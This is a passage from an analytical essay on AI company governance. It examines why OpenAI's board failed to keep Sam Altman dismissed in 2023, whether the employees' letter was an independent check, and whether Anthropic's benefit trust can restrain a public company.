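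A shortage of money could create the same difficulty. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, told TIME that Anthropic's overwhelming priority was to keep up with the most advanced developers. He expected that if it ran short of capital, its directors would feel obliged to consider a partnership with a large technology company or some other unwelcome condition. They would then have to choose between compromise and collapse, much as OpenAI's directors did, even without a dismissal. Colson thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but still insufficient. He wants binding government rules and calls such private structures "extremely illegitimate", so he combines the public-law view with the main complaint of the consent view.

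Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, said in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he had seen nothing in Anthropic's share prospectus that explicitly required decisions such as the release of a dangerous model to be left to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". A good design can reduce that gamble by giving trustees information and no reason to want profit, but the trustees must still decide for themselves when to object.

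The trust's designers claimed less for it than some of their admirers do. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it was not ready to present it as an example for others. Because the trust was an experiment, Anthropic allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change it without the trustees' consent. Noah Feldman, a Harvard law professor who advised the company on the early design, told TIME that even the best designs sometimes fail.

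Still, the design view yields predictions. If it is right, the trust should obtain its majority of the board and keep it as Anthropic grows. It should leave day-to-day commercial decisions alone, and most disagreements should end in private. In an extreme event, the directors it has chosen should be able to hold back a model for further testing, at real cost, without losing their seats. It would count against the design view if shareholders or founders cut the trust's powers because it had become inconvenient, or if the trustees objected to something serious and the company went ahead anyway.

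### The consent view

The letter of 20 November 2023 made the most forceful case for this view because 745 employees signed it. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* reports that one of their complaints was the directors' suggestion that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission. That remark, made by Toner, may have correctly described a charity's duties, but to employees it presumably sounded as if the directors had stopped caring whether the organisation survived.

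Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, argued that the public stood to lose as well. In *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, a Khosla Ventures article from the time of the crisis, he blamed the directors' attachment to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He thought that by misapplying it they could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla had money at stake, but delaying a useful technology hurts the people it would have helped.

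A more principled objection concerns accountability. IAI's *We need to democratize AI* calls it alarming that a company, its people and everyone else were at the mercy of four directors who gave only the vaguest explanation for their actions. It recommends a form of corporate governance with a better claim to represent humanity, which it prefers to both self-appointed boards and slow state regulation. It does not recommend rule by employees or investors.

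Fried and Reiter argue in their paper that boards like OpenAI's can do too much. They call OpenAI's directors "self-appointed mission guardians", people who can override investors for the sake of a mission and whom no investor can remove. A company can reward managers for profits, but a goal such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to measure success, let alone reward it. The usual worry is that guardians without such incentives will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter add that guardians may instead resist that pressure too strongly and cause "double trouble", harming investors and also bringing about the opposite of what the guardians wanted.

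Fried and Reiter's other example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where independent directors tried to end sales in Israel and the parent company, Unilever, responded by making the sales permanent. (Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses.) At OpenAI, Altman stayed, while most of the directors left, as did some of the researchers most interested in safety later on. Fried and Reiter doubt that either disaster would have happened if the directors had answered to people with money at risk.

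At its strongest, the consent view combines these arguments:

1. People with power over an organisation should explain how they use it, and somebody should be able to remove them if they use it badly.
2. OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, no investor or employee could vote them out, and they dismissed Altman without giving an explanation that others could assess.
3. Nobody can easily tell whether directors are serving humanity, so sincere directors can do serious damage to their own mission.
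4. Wrecking an AI company also costs the public whatever good its products would have done.
5. About 97% of the staff, including one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, signed a letter calling on the board to resign. They knew the organisation far better than part-time directors could.
6. The staff had no vote, but they were free to leave, and saying so in advance gave the board a chance to reconsider.

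Therefore the reversal was a healthy check: it corrected a grave mistake when nobody outside the board had a formal way to correct it.

Fried and Reiter do not go nearly this far. They think OpenAI may have ended up less safe, which is not what a healthy check should produce. Their claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their aims assumes that concern about safety was at least part of the motive, whereas WilmerHale concluded that it was not. If the directors simply wanted a chief executive they could believe, they did fail, but the later loss of safety researchers is weaker evidence of that failure.

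A more serious objection is that the consent view blames the directors for a danger that others created. The directors dismissed one man and expected OpenAI to continue. It came close to ruin because employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to take them. If the directors are to blame for that, then any keyholder who refuses a popular chief executive is to blame for whatever the executive's supporters do in return, and no keyholder could ever refuse responsibly. Defenders of the consent view can reply that sensible directors foresee such reactions and take them into account. That is fair, but it amounts to saying that directors should defer to a credible threat to leave, which may come from people who are wrong or have a lot of money at stake.

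The public elected neither the employees nor the directors, and it had no part in the employees' letter, even though the charity existed for its benefit. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* describes the outcome as a victory for extremely rich people who disliked a nonprofit's choice of personnel. The article overstates when it says they forced out the entire board, since D'Angelo stayed. But it is right that investors campaigned alongside the staff, so the number of signatures can't be used to separate the staff's influence from the investors'.

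Fried and Reiter, who make the most explicit predictions in this debate, expect few companies to create guardians whom investors cannot remove. They think OpenAI could suffer another such crisis because its 2025 restructuring left self-appointed directors in control. They consider a crisis much less likely at Anthropic, where a large majority of shareholders can strip the trust of its power, but they accept that this also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. They do not expect shareholders to disempower the trust when humanity is really in danger, partly because shareholders would fear public criticism or government intervention.

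If the consent view is right, a governing body that has a good reason for its decision and explains it should survive a conflict with the company, because staff and investors will recognise the reason. If they drove out such a body anyway, it would be very hard to call their power a check on bad decisions.

### Four questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, and no evidence will settle whether employees or a charity's directors have more right to decide. But the views also differ on four matters of fact.

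One question is whether the OpenAI board would have won if it had behaved better. The design view depends on the claim that better preparation, a clearer explanation or a fuller board would have made a real difference. On the public-law view, these would have prolonged the fight, but the staff and Microsoft would still have had more leverage. *Amoral Drift* is compatible with both answers, since it suggests that the directors' distance from the daily work led them to misjudge how the staff and Microsoft would react. The answer also matters for the consent view, because if a good explanation would have won over the employees, they were revolting against this particular decision and might have accepted a better one.

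It also matters whether the employees acted independently. The consent view treats the 745 signatures as the judgement of 745 informed people. *Amoral Drift* treats them as pressure from people whose shares might have become worthless, at a time when outside investors were withdrawing from a deal to buy some of those shares. Employees could have believed sincerely in Altman and also wanted their money. To settle the question, we would need to know how many would have signed without the shares, the offer from Microsoft or the pressure of seeing everyone else sign.

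The third question is whether a trust like Anthropic's keeps its power once the company is large and investors have more to lose. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics said the listing would test the company's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Frazier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*, discussed with Tallarita what could make such a promise last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Supporters of the design view expect the trust to keep its powers and be able to use them, while supporters of the public-law view would not be surprised if it kept them all but never used one against serious resistance.

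The final question is whether it changes the result if someone outside the company can enforce the body's duties. The public-law view gains its best support if the conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware attached to OpenAI's 2025 restructuring let a safety committee stop a release that the staff and investors want. Fried and Reiter see a danger in these conditions because the conditions protect directors whom investors cannot remove. An enforcer also has to know what is happening. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well a company is governed when it has to disclose little. She also doubted that directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards could easily ignore the potential profits.

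## Did the OpenAI board lose through weakness or through mistakes?

The OpenAI board lost because of its own mistakes, according to the design view, or because it was weak, according to the public-law view. The outcome fits both explanations, so deciding between them depends on whether the board would have won if the directors had prepared properly. Much of the evidence again comes from Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, whose reporters reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that they are a partial record selected to support his claims.

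### What the directors got wrong

The directors had specific complaints but did not publish them. Heath's *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* reproduces part of McCauley's deposition, in which she confirmed six incidents that had counted against Altman. They included his failure to tell the board that a test of GPT-4 in India had gone ahead without a joint safety review, and his alleged claim that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. Employees could have judged a list like that, but instead they read that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Sutskever testified that the board had chosen this phrase carefully, according to Lopatto's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, part of The Verge's running notes on the trial. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* quotes a second statement, from the Sunday, in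 which the directors wrote, again without an example in the quoted passage, that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

The directors were able to explain themselves in private. Murati texted Altman that night that they had walked her through all their reasons. But Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and supposed there might have been some "jealousies", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He had a large investment to protect, but even Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced in board matters. Toner's testimony supports WilmerHale's criticism that the directors acted without a full inquiry. Nobody had looked at Altman's or Brockman's personnel files, or asked Microsoft,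 other investors or customers for their views, Field and Lopatto report in the same trial notes.

Sutskever also said he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. This misjudgment may have been the most damaging error, because directors who foresaw a revolt would have prepared for it or waited.

Some of the secrecy had a purpose, though. In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down over a conflict of interest, but Toner thought the conflict did not meet the standard the directors had just agreed. Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Later that year the board deadlocked over adding a specialist in AI safety, and Toner agreed under questioning that Altman had stalled. The four directors needed every one of their votes, and Altman was trying to change the board's membership, so a leak could easily have ended their plan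 to remove him. Altman's say in who supervised him had therefore weakened the board before anyone threatened to resign.

The board's secrecy before the vote does not explain why it stayed silent afterward. One likely reason is that the best evidence came from Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge and who did not want to tell the staff about her part in it. The board may also have wanted to avoid embarrassing Microsoft, the partner whose help it most needed. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft had run the Indian test without the safety committee's approval, so a full list of complaints would have embarrassed the company.

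### Microsoft's leverage

Besides its investment, Microsoft had built supercomputers for OpenAI and could place its own employees inside the company, according to Nadella's testimony (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The 2023 agreement also gave Microsoft rights to all the technology OpenAI developed before or during the agreement's term, except artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most work as well as people can.

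The licence made the exit threat much stronger. Engineers who quit normally lose access to their employer's technology, but OpenAI's engineers could go to the one company that already had a right to use it.

Microsoft did not use this leverage against the board at first. Murati called Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman he was fired. Later that Friday, Nadella said in a short statement that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with full access to everything it needed, and that it remained committed to Murati and her team (Microsoft, 2023).

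By Saturday evening, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, had lawyers preparing a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., so that the company could support Altman "in whatever way is needed". The papers would be ready to file on Monday morning. Late on Sunday Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, which was ready to take the rest of OpenAI's staff too. GeekWire puts the cost of absorbing them at roughly $25 billion, a figure Nadella confirmed in his deposition. That sum, nearly twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, would have covered pay and the stakes that employees stood to lose.

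Microsoft had good reason to prefer another solution. It had diverted scarce computing power from its own researchers and taken what Nadella called a "massive dependency" on OpenAI, according to GeekWire. He said in his deposition that hiring the team was not what he preferred, but that the worst outcome would have been for its members to go to competitors. By this account, he cared more about keeping the team together than about who led it, which fits his statement on Friday.

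During the crisis Nadella also told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Zilis testified that she took this to mean complete control and found it terrifying. Nadella told the jury that he had been reassuring customers that their products would keep working. Both accounts can be right, because customers could believe that reassurance only if Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI.

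Microsoft's job offer can explain only part of the revolt, because much of it came before the offer was public. Brockman, Pachocki and others resigned on the Friday, and Scott wrote in an email that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. But promising to resign was easier than giving up a salary and a valuable stake, and Microsoft's offer greatly reduced what employees would lose by following through.

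### Why Murati and Sutskever changed sides

Murati's complaints went back at least to a document dated September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman himself. In it she wrote that constant panic about projects and goals was creating chaos. A year later she supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Fortune (2024) reported that she denied having complained to the board about Altman's management. That denial is hard to accept, because Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision.

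The directors told Murati about the dismissal the evening before it happened. She became interim chief executive, but according to Toner she did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind." Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling her team what she had told the board.

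By Sunday night Murati was working to bring Altman back. She and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours, and she told him she hoped Nadella could help undo the decision. Her signature was the first on the employees' letter. On Monday morning she wrote to Scott that they were close to having the board resign.

She testified that her concerns had been entirely about management, and that she had wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. She also testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field in the Verge notes. If all this is true, she may never have wanted Altman dismissed. In that case, the directors wrongly assumed that she supported dismissing him because she agreed with the complaints, and they could have found out by asking her before they signed.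 Her lack of support also seems to have begun well before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Her case is therefore mainly evidence of a mistake, although a manager who waits to see who will win is also responding to power.

Sutskever had certainly wanted Altman out. He called his reversal "a Hail Mary" to save OpenAI. Another possibility is that he wanted to protect his vested equity, worth about $4 billion. Lightcap estimated that paying employees for their shares would cost $25 billion without Sutskever's and $29 billion with them, so someone had evidently considered leaving him out. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

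His reversal is better evidence of the board's weakness than Murati's is. He knew the complaints and had written most of them down, so a fuller explanation could not have changed his mind. By his own account, he reversed himself because the revolt, which he had not foreseen, endangered the company.

### The approach to Anthropic

The discussion of a merger with Anthropic shows how few options the directors had by the first weekend. Toner disputes Sutskever's recollection that she and the other outside directors were in favour. In a social media post quoted by Marketing AI Institute, she wrote that she had not arranged the call with Anthropic and that the other directors had not supported a merger. In her deposition, she said that a merger, with Dario Amodei as chief executive, was "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones. Toner and Sutskever may disagree partly over whether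 seriously considering a merger amounts to supporting it.

A merger might have helped with both of the board's problems. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, knew OpenAI from the inside, and its researchers could have replaced some of those who left. But a merger would probably have needed Microsoft's consent. According to an internal OpenAI memo from 2019, Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over major decisions, including any merger or dissolution. Investors in the partnership voted on these decisions in proportion to their contributions, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. The directors could have appointed Amodei without asking Microsoft, if he had been willing, but they could not have combined the companies over its objection. Of the ways to rescue the dismissal, a merger most clearly ran into a legal limit on the board's power.

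### What the directors could still have done on 21 November

After Sutskever signed the letter, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes. If the 2016 bylaws still applied, they could have removed Sutskever, appointed new directors, kept Shear as chief executive and published their reasons. No employee or investor had a vote to stop them. According to The Mendocino Voice, Schizer, the expert witness on nonprofits, testified that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. An attorney general could have gone to court, but would have had to show that the directors were failing in their duty.

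If the board had held out, it would probably have lost the company. The charity would have kept its models, contracts and customers, but with few people left to run them. Microsoft could have used its licence and OpenAI's former staff to continue much the same work, under directors who owed their duties to its shareholders. This weakens Toner's remark that destroying OpenAI could be consistent with the mission. Destroying the company might serve humanity if it stopped dangerous work, but in November 2023 it would mostly have moved the work to Microsoft, where the charity had no authority.

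The three directors' reasons for settling are less certain than Sutskever's. Murati had told Altman on the Sunday night that the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep him away from AGI. That was her description, in a text to a man they had just dismissed, and it fits badly with what they did. They had been discussing terms since Saturday. Altman wrote on Sunday that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree on a new set of directors, and that he and Nadella had rejected the proposal. By then the directors seem to have cared more about who would replace them than about keeping their seats.

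The old board had bargaining power because only it could transfer legal control of the company, even if employees carried out their threat to leave.

Texts from the Tuesday show the terms changing. Nadella at first understood the plan to be a board of five, apparently including Altman. Later that day Altman proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, without himself. Smith objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky, since he would be deciding Altman's future. Altman answered that the arrangement was "bullshit" but that he wanted to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept it.

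Microsoft's executives proposed their own candidates for the board, and Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in safety, Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, GeekWire reports. He also said that the board could have ignored him, and at first it largely did. None of the 14 people Microsoft suggested joined in November, according to Lopatto, though one, Desmond-Hellmann, joined the following March.

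The directors therefore won a substantive concession by keeping both Altman and Microsoft's candidates off the first new board. But McCauley doubted that Taylor could be impartial about Altman, who had proposed him as a director earlier that year, and Bloomberg News had reported that Taylor was also on a list of replacements drawn up by investors. The old board does not seem to have secured a published report of the inquiry into Altman's conduct or a minimum period before he could return as a director, and he rejoined the board within four months. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, described the settlement as a good result for Microsoft the day after it was reached. The terms were respectable for a group with three votes and almost no staff, but they did little to strengthen future oversight of Altman.

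### A better-prepared dismissal

Suppose the directors had been ready on 16 November with a public explanation that included examples, a successor who had promised to defend the decision, and a plan for telling Microsoft. Suppose also that Altman's popularity, the employees' stakes and Microsoft's licence were unchanged.

Advance notice to Microsoft is the riskiest change. Nadella and Altman worked closely together, and a warning several days ahead might have reached Altman and ended the plan. A call an hour or two before the announcement, with reasons, would have been safer. It would also have dealt with Nadella's public complaint that week that "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). His Friday statement suggests he could have accepted Murati if OpenAI had stayed calm. But the call would not have removed his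 interest in keeping the researchers from going to Google.

A committed successor would have changed more. If Murati had told the staff on Friday that she had raised some of these concerns herself, the senior managers would have been divided. The board would not have needed a third chief executive by Sunday, a change the employees' letter listed as a grievance. If the directors had asked her to commit on Thursday night and she had refused, they would have learned that they had no successor while they could still postpone the firing. Asking her risked a leak, but they told her that night anyway, and Altman apparently heard nothing until shortly before the call.

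Altman would have disputed the explanation. He described ChatGPT as a research preview built on existing technology and said the board had been talking about a chat product for months. Much of Sutskever's memo was also secondhand, so the directors might have done better to suspend Altman while lawyers checked it. That would have given employees a reason to wait for the result, although Altman and his allies could have used the time to organise.

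| Pressure on the board | With an explanation, a committed successor and notice to Microsoft |
|---|---|
| Staff did not know why Altman had gone | Mostly disappears, though he would dispute the examples |
| No chief executive defended the decision | Disappears for as long as the successor holds firm |
| Microsoft was surprised and uninformed | Mostly disappears |
| Altman's closest colleagues resigned | Remains |
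| Altman could start or join a rival | Remains |
| Microsoft could hire the staff and use the technology | Remains |
| Employees would lose money if OpenAI collapsed | Remains, but matters less if fewer people leave |

The rest depends mostly on how many employees would have stayed. An employee who expects everyone else to leave has little reason to stay, since the company and the employee's stake in it will soon be worth much less. If even a third of the staff had seemed likely to stay, leaving would have looked less urgent, and Microsoft would have had a working partner to protect. In its Sunday statement, Microsoft had already promised to work with Shear as well as to hire Altman and Brockman. Most likely, the dismissal would have held and OpenAI would have survived under someone else, but it would have lost Brockman and many researchers along with Altman.

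That seems somewhat more likely than another reversal, so the mistakes probably did decide the outcome in 2023. But an important part of the public-law view still holds, because OpenAI's directors had very little room for error. Most boards can survive a clumsy dismissal because the staff can't all leave for the same place. OpenAI's staff could, because the company had a partner that was able to employ everyone and already had a licence to the technology. The directors would have been in a worse position if they had been refusing something profitable, such as a new model, because even a good explanation would not have reduced the financial loss to staff and investors.

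Three kinds of evidence could change this estimate. Employees' private messages from the first two days would show whether they turned against the board because it had explained nothing, or committed themselves only after Microsoft had promised to pay. Microsoft's internal discussions between Friday's statement and Saturday evening could show whether Nadella would have stayed with Murati if she had defended the decision. Smith's message about supporting Altman in whatever way he needed suggests that Nadella would not have, but Smith wrote it after the resignations had begun. A full account from D'Angelo of the Tuesday talks could establish whether the last three directors settled because they thought OpenAI was finished or because they had found successors they could accept.

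## Were the employees an independent check?

Hardly any of the 745 employees who signed the letter had read Sutskever's memo or knew what Murati had told the directors, so they could not judge whether Altman had misled the board. This weakens the consent view, which relies heavily on the idea that people who knew OpenAI well had decided the board was wrong. The employees could judge the board's explanation, which was poor. Whether their letter was an independent check depends on why they signed it, and on whether OpenAI's staff, who helped Altman return, have ever restrained a leader.

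### The letter of 20 November

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the main passage of the employees' letter. The signatories wanted every director to resign, the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and Altman and Brockman to return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the two men at Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them. In the next sentence they were firmer, saying they would take this step "imminently".

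The employees settled for less than this and stayed, even though D'Angelo kept his seat. Some directors seem to have suspected that employees were less willing to quit than they claimed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that the board was ready to test whether they would.

The list of names grew quickly. The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge* puts the news of Microsoft's hiring of Altman at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time on Monday and the news of the letter at 6:49 a.m. The letter's final wording can't be much older than the first of these items, because it mentions Microsoft's new subsidiary. About 500 people, roughly two-thirds of the staff, had signed at the outset, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, and many of them must have signed in the middle of the night. Data Center Dynamics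 first reported 505 names and later changed the figure to 721. Platformer reported that more than 95% of the staff had signed by mid-afternoon, and The Irish Times counted 747 names by the end of the day, two more than the figure usually given.

The employees may have had help with their letter. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, wrote that morning that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it. She did not name the firm, and this is one journalist's information. If she was right, people who stood to lose an investment helped write the threat that the consent view attributes to the staff.

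### Why people signed

Some employees said they trusted Altman. Chelsea Voss, an engineer hired in 2019 to work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), posted on X as chelseavoss (2023) that Altman and Brockman had earned her trust "over and over and over again" in four years. She posted this on Tuesday afternoon in California, after nearly all her colleagues had signed the letter. She was therefore siding with the majority and with a boss who might soon return. Her praise may well have been sincere, but it is weak evidence of what she would have done alone.

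Anger at the board was also widespread. Williams (2023) described in Fortune how employees were shocked by a dismissal that came with little or no warning and vague reasons. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing" the company.

The best evidence that this anger was sincere comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who refused to sign the letter. He worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI far more capable than people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that by Monday morning he thought the board should probably resign, because it had lost too much credibility with the employees. OpenAI had fired him by then, so he had no reason to flatter its leaders. He would not sign because the letter did not call for an independent board. This objection is a little unfair, since the letter asked for two independent directors, but one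 of the two people it suggested was Taylor, whom Altman had proposed for the board earlier that year.

Other employees were afraid that OpenAI would collapse. In The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024), Toner said that people inside the company heard early on that either Altman came back immediately, with no accountability and a new board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. She pointed out that the eventual settlement was neither. An employee who believed these were the only options could sign without thinking that Altman had behaved well.

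OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were in the middle of a *tender offer*, an organised sale in which investors buy shares from existing holders. Thrive Capital, possibly with others, had offered to buy at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Shontell reported that the offer was due to close at the beginning of December, that no money had moved yet, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Thrive went ahead with the offer after he returned.

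The timing gave employees a strong reason to want Altman in charge, whatever they thought of him. They could sell their shares if he returned, or follow him to Microsoft and at least stay employed if he didn't. Staying at OpenAI without him, as the board needed them to do, was the worst choice financially. This doesn't prove that they signed for money. Toner acknowledged that some were about to make a lot of it, while others loved their team or cared about the work.

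Colleagues also pressured one another. Aschenbrenner said he had faced pressure to sign, and The Irish Times reported that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides. Toner said that people were afraid to oppose Altman because they had seen him retaliate against critics. She later described a collective action problem in *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board*, a conversation with Spencer Greenberg (2025). As long as people expect a leader to stay in power, each of them is better off keeping quiet, so nobody learns how many critics there are. Toner has an obvious interest in believing that silent supporters existed, but her explanation fits the behaviour of Murati, who complained to the directors in private and put her name first on the letter.

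### How a public list changes the choice

The letter listed its signatories, including Murati and Sutskever, Gulf News reported, so anyone deciding whether to sign could see who already had. Suppose a company has 100 employees, and each will sign once a certain number of names are on the list.

| Employees | Names they need to see before signing | Total signatures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20 |
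| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 40 | 70 |
| 27 | 70 | 97 |
| 3 | Would never sign | 97 |

The letter ends with 97 names, although only 20 people would have signed it on their own. If one of those 20 instead waits until there are 20 names, only 19 people sign, nobody else's condition is met, and the letter stops there. The other 99 employees hold exactly the same views in both cases, but the letter now looks like a minor complaint instead of a nearly unanimous revolt.

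The 97% figure is weak evidence of how many employees would have signed on their own. It also doesn't show that those who wouldn't have were insincere. Someone may wait for 40 names out of fear, or because the signatures of 40 respected colleagues are a good reason to think again. Sutskever's name must have been especially persuasive at OpenAI, since he had voted for the dismissal and knew the reasons. Many employees would naturally have read it as an admission that the complaints were wrong, but he later testified that he signed to save the company.

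The growing list of signatures also put pressure on employees who had not signed, because it made them easier to identify. When 505 of the 770 employees had signed, being among the other 265 meant little. Once 745 had signed, the remaining 25 were few enough for a returning chief executive to remember. Collecting the signatures in secret would have removed this pressure but not the financial pressure, because each departure would still have made OpenAI a worse place to stay.

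The first 500 signatures are better evidence of what employees wanted than the last 240, because the later signers could see that most of the company had already signed. Even the early signers may have been influenced by who else was on the list. The evidence doesn't support an estimate of how many signers were sincere, but it seems likely that most employees opposed the board, given that even Aschenbrenner thought the board should go.

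### What departing staff could not say

Few ordinary signatories have publicly explained why they signed. For those who later quit, OpenAI's exit terms may be one reason. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Simon Willison, described an agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned).

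Jacob Hilton, a former researcher, wrote that he had signed only to keep his equity, according to Fortune (2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his equity so he could speak. Aschenbrenner turned down nearly $1 million. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, but accepted that the term should not have been there.

The terms probably did not push many people to sign the letter, because employees generally saw them only when they left. But a former employee who had signed out of fear would have risked a fortune by saying so later, so the shortage of such admissions is only weak evidence that nobody was afraid.

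### When staff opposed their own managers

Aschenbrenner's case shows how an employee could help a board supervise a company, and how the employee might suffer for it. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's protection against theft of its technology was badly inadequate. After a serious security incident he sent it to a couple of directors, who apparently pressed the executives about it. The personnel department then gave him an official warning. He says that when OpenAI fired him in 2024, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again. OpenAI told employees that he had leaked information. He says the leak was a planning document that he had shared with three outside researchers for comment, as colleagues often did.

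He also says a lawyer asked him about his loyalty to the company and what he did during the board crisis. He named Andrej Karpathy and Jan Leike as the most senior people who had not signed the letter, and both had left by June 2024. They may have left for other reasons, but employees who noticed the pattern would have had reason to sign the next letter.

Leike and Sutskever had led the superalignment team, which dissolved after both left in May 2024. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power, but Aschenbrenner says the company decided not to keep that promise. The departures drew attention to that decision but did not reverse it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a June open letter in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing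 concerns about risks. By April 2025, some former employees had stopped appealing to the company and were asking California's attorney general to block its restructuring, according to Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*.

The resignations of 2026 followed a similar course. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, reported a surge of public attention. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Neither resignation is known to have reversed a particular decision. When one employee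 resigns, the company loses little labour and has one fewer internal critic.

That October OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of a press leak and write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. They addressed their letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, so they still hoped that a small group with formal authority would listen.

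Larger groups have not always done better. Nearly 100 OpenAI employees backed the limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that Anthropic had defended in its talks with the Pentagon, Hvylya reports, citing The Atlantic. Their letter emerged hours after Altman announced his own deal with the Pentagon. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed another petition, on pacing the development of AI. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, so fewer than one in ten signed.

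The employees' clearest success concerned Brockman's political donations. He and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a fund that campaigns against candidates who favour stricter AI regulation (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). He later told staff that he had no plans to give the second $25 million (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Lovely (2026, *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*) drew on internal messages and credited the employees, though Brockman also faced intense criticism from outside the company. Staff pressure did change a leader's mind here, but the money was his own, and withholding it cost OpenAI no revenue and delayed no product.

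### When mass refusal restrains a leader

The employees in 2023 had advantages that these later critics lacked. Senior managers signed with them, investors wanted the same result, and another employer was ready to hire them all. Staff who oppose a chief executive are usually opposed by the managers who set their pay and can fire them, and they have to find one another secretly.

Suppose a chief executive wanted to release a profitable model that many employees thought dangerous, a few weeks before a share sale. Threatening to leave would then put the employees' money at risk, whereas in 2023 it helped protect it. The first people to sign a letter would be exposed, and many others would wait to see more names. A letter like the one that drew 745 signatures in a day might draw 40. The threat to leave is therefore least dependable in the situation OpenAI's board was supposed to handle. The threat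 will also weaken if AI systems take over more of the work that makes these employees hard to replace.

The staff did check the board in 2023, and a board that dismisses someone without a usable explanation probably needs checking. But they were not independent of Altman, whom they helped reinstate, or of the investors who wanted him back. Proponents of the consent view can fairly say that most employees had lost confidence in the directors, but the letter doesn't show that those employees had examined the case against Altman and rejected it.

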